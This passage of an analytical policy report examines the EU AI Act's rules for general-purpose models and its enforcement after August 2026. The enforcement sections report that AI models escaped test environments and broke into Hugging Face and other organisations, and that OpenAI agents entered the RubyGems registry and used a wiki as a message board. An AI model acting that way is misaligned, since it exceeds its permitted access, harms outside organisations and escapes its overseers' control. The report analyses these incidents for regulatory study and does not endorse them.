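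Eight of the Act's negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, that optional treatment of these risks "was never the intention" of the deal, and asked her to reject such a code if necessary. Brando Benifei, who had led the negotiations for the Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had led them for the Spanish presidency, both signed, as did Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak, who had defended the rules on foundation models in 2023. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had taken part in the drafting, called the change "UNACCEPTABLE".

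A wider group of organisations and academics supported the negotiators in *Civil society's urgent warning* and responded to the drafters' arguments. The drafters had wanted to make compliance easy by building on many companies' existing safety frameworks. The signatories replied that all but one of these frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. The drafters had also argued that harm to rights arises mainly in finished products, which other parts of the Act cover. The signatories replied that some of it comes from how developers train a model, and that product makers' duties do not relieve the model's developer of its own.

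The legal disagreement was about whether a systemic risk has to arise from a model's advanced capabilities. The negotiators said the drafters had confused the test for putting a model in the upper tier with the range of risks its provider must then assess. The Act's definition gives the drafters some support, because it limits systemic risks to those "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, and even a small, old model can produce biased answers about job applicants. But the same definition names fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can damage, so it is hard to justify making that whole category of risk optional.

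Two of the groups that signed the civil society letter, Pour Demain and The Future Society, work mainly on catastrophic risk. They saw no need to choose between addressing loss of control and protecting rights. This weakens the claim that safety advocates as a group pushed rights aside, though it does not show who influenced the drafters.

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) made the opposite complaint about the same draft. The company hosts open-source models, so it has a stake in light rules for them. It accepted only cyber offence as a concrete risk that developers could measure. It described loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario", cited a study finding that current models posed no immediate biological risk, and noted that the draft left developers to define "harmful manipulation" for themselves. In its view, large companies could produce some results on these risks, but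 small teams could not prove that they had taken due care. It suggested moving the other three risks to the optional list, while rights groups were protesting that the risks they cared about had been put on that list.

The point about manipulation was fair, but later events have undermined the dismissal of loss of control. By November 2026 the AI Office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about all cases in which their models had breached containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

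The final Code kept the four compulsory risks but gave the rights groups part of what they wanted by again requiring companies to look for risks to fundamental rights, though they may not find any. The rest of the Act gives more weight to rights, through its bans and its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. The drafters could argue that those rules are the proper place to address such harms, but that argument became weaker when the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027.

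### Effective altruism in the AI Office

The dispute over priorities later extended to the people who enforce the rules. Bertuzzi (2026), a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, reported in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism. This movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members give high priority to preventing AI catastrophes. Bertuzzi wrote that a catastrophe-focused agenda was gaining influence in the Office and could affect how it regulates companies.

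If he is right, safety advocates won influence over enforcement as well as the text. Critics can fairly ask whether officials with a shared outlook will neglect other harms. But links to a movement do not show that an official made a particular decision because of it, and a unit that supervises catastrophic risks will attract people who worry about them. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen, who is politically responsible for the Office, told the Parliament that the safety unit has more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Those backgrounds answer doubts about the staff's competence but do not show whether they are effective altruists.

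The Office's advisory bodies represent both outlooks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher known for his work on existential risk, chairs the Scientific Panel. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a rights group that signed the 2025 letter, co-chairs the Advisory Forum. In November 2026 the panel discussed harmful manipulation and "socio-technical risks" as well as weapons and loss of control. That agenda gives no sign that catastrophic risks have displaced other concerns, though the Office may divide its effort differently.

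Some rights advocates also reject a strict choice between present harms and long-term risks. AlgorithmWatch's *Position Paper* criticises effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the long-term future deserves great moral weight. The group works mainly on present harms and thinks talk of superintelligence gets too much attention, but it says it takes long-term risks seriously.

### A rushed law that costs Europe innovation

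Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter at the Commission, now doubts "whether AI technology should be regulated at all" and would have preferred to close specific legal gaps. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an essay on Europe's competitiveness, quotes his September 2025 interview with the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. He said that ChatGPT arrived when the Council was a week from finishing its draft and created "enormous time pressure". It also fed "apocalyptic scenarios", while the Future of Life Institute was calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Lawmakers added a section on general-purpose models to the nearly finished law instead of starting a separate process, because their terms were ending and they wanted to show results.

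The essay argues that the Act will make Europe miss a technological transformation. It counts 40 large foundation models from American companies in 2024, 15 from China and three from the EU. In *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, Erixon calls for cancelling the Act and writing a better one. He works at ECIPE, a free-market think tank, and writes that he has heard and voiced similar concerns for years. Mazzini is more moderate in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, published by the investment firm Brighteye. He warns that compliance costs could be prohibitive for start-ups but says the Act's success depends on how the EU enforces and adapts it.

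The complaint about haste is partly right. Work on general-purpose AI had begun well before ChatGPT, but the upper tier took shape in about the last six weeks of the negotiations. The negotiators settled the structure and left much of the substance to the Code. This gave experts time to work out the details but moved important choices, such as the list of risks, out of the legislature.

The evidence on innovation is weaker. The count of models is for 2024, before the duties on general-purpose models applied, so those duties could hardly have caused the gap. The patent figures in a parliamentary question, *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Androuët, 2024), also predate the Act. Androuët, a French member of the right-wing Patriots for Europe group, noted that only 2% of AI patents between 2010 and 2022 came from the EU and the UK. Such figures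 show that Europe was already behind, which may be a reason to avoid new costs, but they do not measure what this law costs.

The essay's main example also concerns the Act's high-risk rules rather than its duties on systemic-risk models. An American entrepreneur said he would avoid Europe because the Act treats products like his, which adapts lessons to each child, as high-risk. Silicon Continent concedes that the high-risk categories predate the rush over general-purpose models. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whom the essay cites in support, asked for a pause in the high-risk rules. The duties on systemic-risk models may still be expensive, but their direct costs fall on developers of very large models, not on start-ups that build products on top of them. That distinction will be a weaker defence of the duties if the systemic-risk threshold comes to cover hundreds of models.

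### Where the critics contradict one another

After the Parliament's vote in March 2024, City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, complained that the Act does "surprisingly little" about the most catastrophic risks and concentrates on bias and discrimination. But it praised the extra scrutiny of developers of the most advanced models as the law's "most reasonable and well-targeted provision". It wanted a narrow law on catastrophic risk and feared that Europe's broader approach would delay releases, hinder defensive uses of AI and turn American politics against AI safety.

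The magazine and the rights groups describe the law differently, but each is right about part of it. The Act as a whole mostly covers uses that affect people's rights and safety, while the Code's compulsory list mostly covers catastrophe. Free-market critics also disagree about what to repeal, since City Journal would keep the chapter that Mazzini considers a product of panic.

Critics also disagree about the strength of the rules. Silicon Continent complains that the guidelines and codes on general-purpose models are not binding but add ambiguity. Sceptics who doubt the Act improves safety agree that the Code is not binding and conclude that companies can ignore it. Both could be right if the law produced expensive paperwork without changing behaviour, as the December 2023 commenter feared. But critics cannot consistently claim both that companies will ignore the rules and that obeying them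 will ruin Europe's AI industry.

The proposed remedies for the threshold also conflict with each other. To cover ESM3 automatically, the EU would have to widen the definition of a general-purpose model and lower the threshold, which would also cover more of the small developers whom Hugging Face wants to protect. Raising the threshold would reduce the burden on those developers but exempt more capable models. The Commission could ease this conflict by designating individual dangerous models without lowering the threshold for everyone else. But it could designate ESM3 only if it first accepted that the model is general-purpose.

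## What enforcement since August 2026 shows

Before August 2026, most arguments about the Act concerned a text that nobody could yet enforce. Since then, the AI Office has had enforcement powers, and a series of accidents at the leading AI companies has given it reason to use them. These events provide some evidence on whether the Act applies when danger arises and whether it changes how companies behave.

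### Models that broke out of their tests

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a model-hosting company that had likened loss of control to science fiction in 2025. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar case at Google, which said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, treating them as part of the exercise.

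Two further cases involved OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In May, some of them got into RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said the agents had sought internet access only for "harmless tasks" and to collect public information. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), published on a German trade site, reports that OpenAI agents also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, which the company confirmed on 5 September.

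The known damage was small compared with the catastrophes that safety advocates worry about. But loss of control and cyber offence are both on the Code's compulsory list of risks, and here they occurred together. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the organisations that the Claude and Gemini models entered also happened while companies were testing models, not while customers were using them. That fits poorly with a law that depends so heavily on when a company places a model on the market.

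### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, a digital policy expert at the European think tank cep, applied this exemption to the July break-in. The model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, and he reads the duty to report serious incidents as covering only models on the market. He therefore concluded that the most consequential AI security incident so far probably fell outside the reporting rules. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model supports him, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

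Küsters considers this gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before they release a model. He compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

The European Commission takes a much broader view. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the large pre-training run, the first main stage of training, until the model is retired. On this view, the duties begin long before anyone can buy the model.

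The Act's text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires companies to deal with risks that stem from a model's development, not only its release or use. A company may also have to notify the Commission about a model before its training ends. These provisions would make little sense if the Act did not cover models before release. However, the research exemption is in the Act itself, while the detailed account of the lifecycle comes from non-binding Commission guidelines. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts do not yet agree on what the AI Office can do about a model that a company has not finished testing. He described the Act as "product legislation", built around placing products on the market.

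The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, a phrase the Act uses for planned trials outside the laboratory. An accidental escape fits that description badly, even if the model has broken into another company's servers.

The lawyers Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies might not have to report future incidents.

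The Commission's guidelines suggest that luck could decide whether the exemption applies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies from an organisation that evaluates frontier models, quotes the relevant passage. The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, before and after release. If an unreleased model escapes and comes from the same run as a model already on sale in the EU, the company has already placed "the model" on the market, so the exemption should no longer apply. The company has a much stronger claim to the exemption if the escaped model comes from a new run that has not yet led to a product. Two identical accidents could therefore have different legal consequences depending on which training run the models came from, even though that doesn't indicate how dangerous they are.

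This matters for Hugging Face because, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes that finding and argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. The Commission already counts some internal uses as placing on the market, and using a research model to help build commercial models might be one of them, though a company could reply that the exemption exists to protect research. OpenAI's wording also implies that other models took part. If one of them was already on the market, the duty to report could apply through that model.

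Even if the duties apply to a model that is still being tested, the strongest remedies may not, because a company cannot withdraw or recall a model it has never released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the model and was now using a different one. He wants regulators to clarify which safeguards they can demand, perhaps including limits on a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

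The Commission may have found a way around part of the dispute. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Stanciuc. The Commission could then pursue a company for assessing its model badly, without showing that the break-in itself infringed the Act. This is probably its best argument, since it relies on the part of Article 55 that mentions development, but no court has tested it.

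### Which incidents OpenAI reported

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. It did not report the RubyGems incident, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* on 18 September. The Office knew about the RubyGems incident by then and was in contact with OpenAI, but only after independent security researchers published an account of it on 11 September, four months after it happened.

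Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed to Reuters on 7 September that OpenAI had submitted a report, but Euractiv writes that OpenAI did not report the incident. The Commission would not say when it received the report Cornelißen describes. OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew of the incident weeks before confirming it publicly. The timing matters because the Code's reporting deadlines start when the company learns of its model's involvement.

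It is also uncertain whether OpenAI broke the law over RubyGems. Soares says the Act required a report that OpenAI did not file, but Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. OpenAI said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, but what counts as "serious" is still open to argument. Euractiv observes that the Hugging Face incident appears to be the most serious of OpenAI's known incidents, which suggests that the company interprets its reporting duty narrowly.

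The RubyGems incident is better evidence than the Hugging Face break-in of whether the Act changes conduct. OpenAI also disclosed the break-in publicly, so the Commission would have learned of it without a reporting duty, though perhaps in less detail. A reporting duty is most useful for incidents that outsiders do not know about. RubyGems is the one clear example, and there the Office received no report and outsiders discovered the incident. One case does not show that the duty has failed, and OpenAI may have believed in good faith that the incident was too minor to report. But advocates cannot yet point to an incident that became known because of the Act.

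OpenAI did change its practice soon afterwards. On 16 September it disclosed further cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions, and announced an internal framework for reporting such incidents faster. The Commission may deserve some credit, since its spokesman Thomas Regnier had warned earlier that month that incident reports were "not just a tick-box". But the announcement came five days after the researchers' account of RubyGems and amid public warnings from current and former employees of AI companies, so embarrassment could explain it as well as the law does.

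### The requests for information

The Commission has sent formal requests for information in at least two rounds. The table lists each round separately, along with questions that the press reported in November.

| When | Recipients | Subjects | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2026 | More than 30 providers | Safety and security; copyright and transparency | Mätzler; Cornelißen |
| October 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Details of the break-ins, and whether they affected organisations in the EU | Stanciuc |
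| Reported in November 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Number of incidents, effects in the EU, changes in safety practices, and whether new models are harder to monitor | Uuk |

The August round was a general check on compliance. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes that supervision before August had been "very cooperative". The new letters were titled "Simple request for information", but he found them less simple than the title suggests. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Commission vice-president Virkkunen said on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The other questions covered evaluation by outsiders and monitoring of how people use the models.

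It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received the August requests. Virkkunen said the requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. But Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, writes that they went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, and the Commission said it was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The October round dealt with the incidents themselves. The two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin takes this from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The formal requests exposed the companies to fines if their answers were incomplete or misleading. Uuk's November summary of questions may describe a third round or give more detail on the October one. Stanciuc's account from December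 mentions only the October round.

As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, although Euronews called its requests for information an investigation. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

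The Commission's public language has been stronger than its actions. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time" for the companies "to get their house in order", and that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with particular incidents. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was by then testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This testing gives European officials first-hand knowledge of two leading models, but ENISA does not enforce these duties.

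The AI Office has shown in four months that it will use its powers to ask questions. It started within about three weeks and sought more than the two companies volunteered. This counts against the view that the rules exist only on paper, though a request takes a regulator little effort and requires no change in a model. Four months is too short to show whether the Commission will punish anyone, because the procedure that leads to a fine takes time and even a determined regulator would probably not have fined anyone by December. The duties already applied when the RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents took place, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August, so the incidents cannot show whether the threat of fines deters carelessness.

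### Whether companies' safety frameworks changed

If companies added measures to their Safety and Security Frameworks after the Code came out, that would be good evidence that the Act changed their conduct. But the Code's drafters deliberately built on frameworks that many companies already had, so a company can comply with much of the Code by continuing to do what it did before.

The August 2025 version of METR's template draws mainly on the Code, but also on a document about what companies' safety policies already had in common. By November 2025 METR had added California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and the template marks separately what comes from the EU rules, from California and from neither. Since California also requires a framework, a change that a company made in 2026 might be due to either law or to both.

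If the Code changed companies' frameworks, it most likely did so by filling gaps that Campos, who advises companies, saw in the older ones, such as the selective choice of risks. A convincing study would compare each company's framework from before the Code with its current one, measure by measure, and check whether companies that did not sign made the same changes. It would also have to look at what the companies did, because a framework only states what a company promises to do. METR wrote its own template to meet or exceed the Code's requirements, but warns that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

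The template shows what the Commission's lifecycle view would mean in practice. A company would begin assessing a model when pre-training starts. It would run lighter tests each time effective compute doubled, after each later stage of training, and before giving the model new tools or giving more teams access to it. These tests could reveal a dangerous ability months before release. But the Hugging Face and Gemini break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests, and the Act requires testing. More tests make the public safer only if the company can contain the model during them, so the Office was right to ask about containment in its first requests.

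The answers to the later requests may provide better evidence, since the Commission asked how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices after the incidents. Outsiders will probably see little of them unless the Commission publishes a decision. Other pressures will also make the answers hard to interpret. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. For a few days the companies were asking for more restraint than the Commission, which replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

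### What participants want now

Safety advocates mostly want the Commission to go further with the powers it has. Uuk, the Future of Life Institute's head of European policy, told his readers in September that the requests were a necessary first step but "not enough to enforce the AI Act", as Soares reports. In November The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, sent their open letter to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet. By Uuk's summary, they argue that the latest models have acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities and that AI systems have already attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. They want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market.

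The groups also want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare, such as the compute they used and their test results. This is their most persuasive request, because the AI Office learned of the RubyGems incident through an investigation by independent researchers and cannot count on them to find the next one. In their letter, the groups also ask the EU to back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

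Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office already has the legal powers it needs. He told Soares that the Commission must give it "the political backing, resources, and technical expertise to act immediately". He has a stake in the Act's success, and the powers he lists include restricting or recalling models "placed on the EU market", a condition that the summer's incidents put in doubt. More staff and political support would help the Office check companies' claims, but they would not settle what the research exemption covers. Küsters addresses that problem more directly by asking the Commission and the AI Office to clarify how companies should report serious incidents that occur before release, through the Code, new guidance or a separate mechanism.

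Others want companies to pay for the harm they cause. Jahangir (2026) interviewed Uuk and Benifei for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* amid renewed calls for EU rules on AI liability. The withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive had left gaps. Liability could give a company a reason to contain its models even where the AI Office's powers are uncertain. But existing law has a similar weakness. Gori points out that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. A company whose model escaped from a test could try the same defence, and a court would then have to decide how much the company should have done to prevent the escape.
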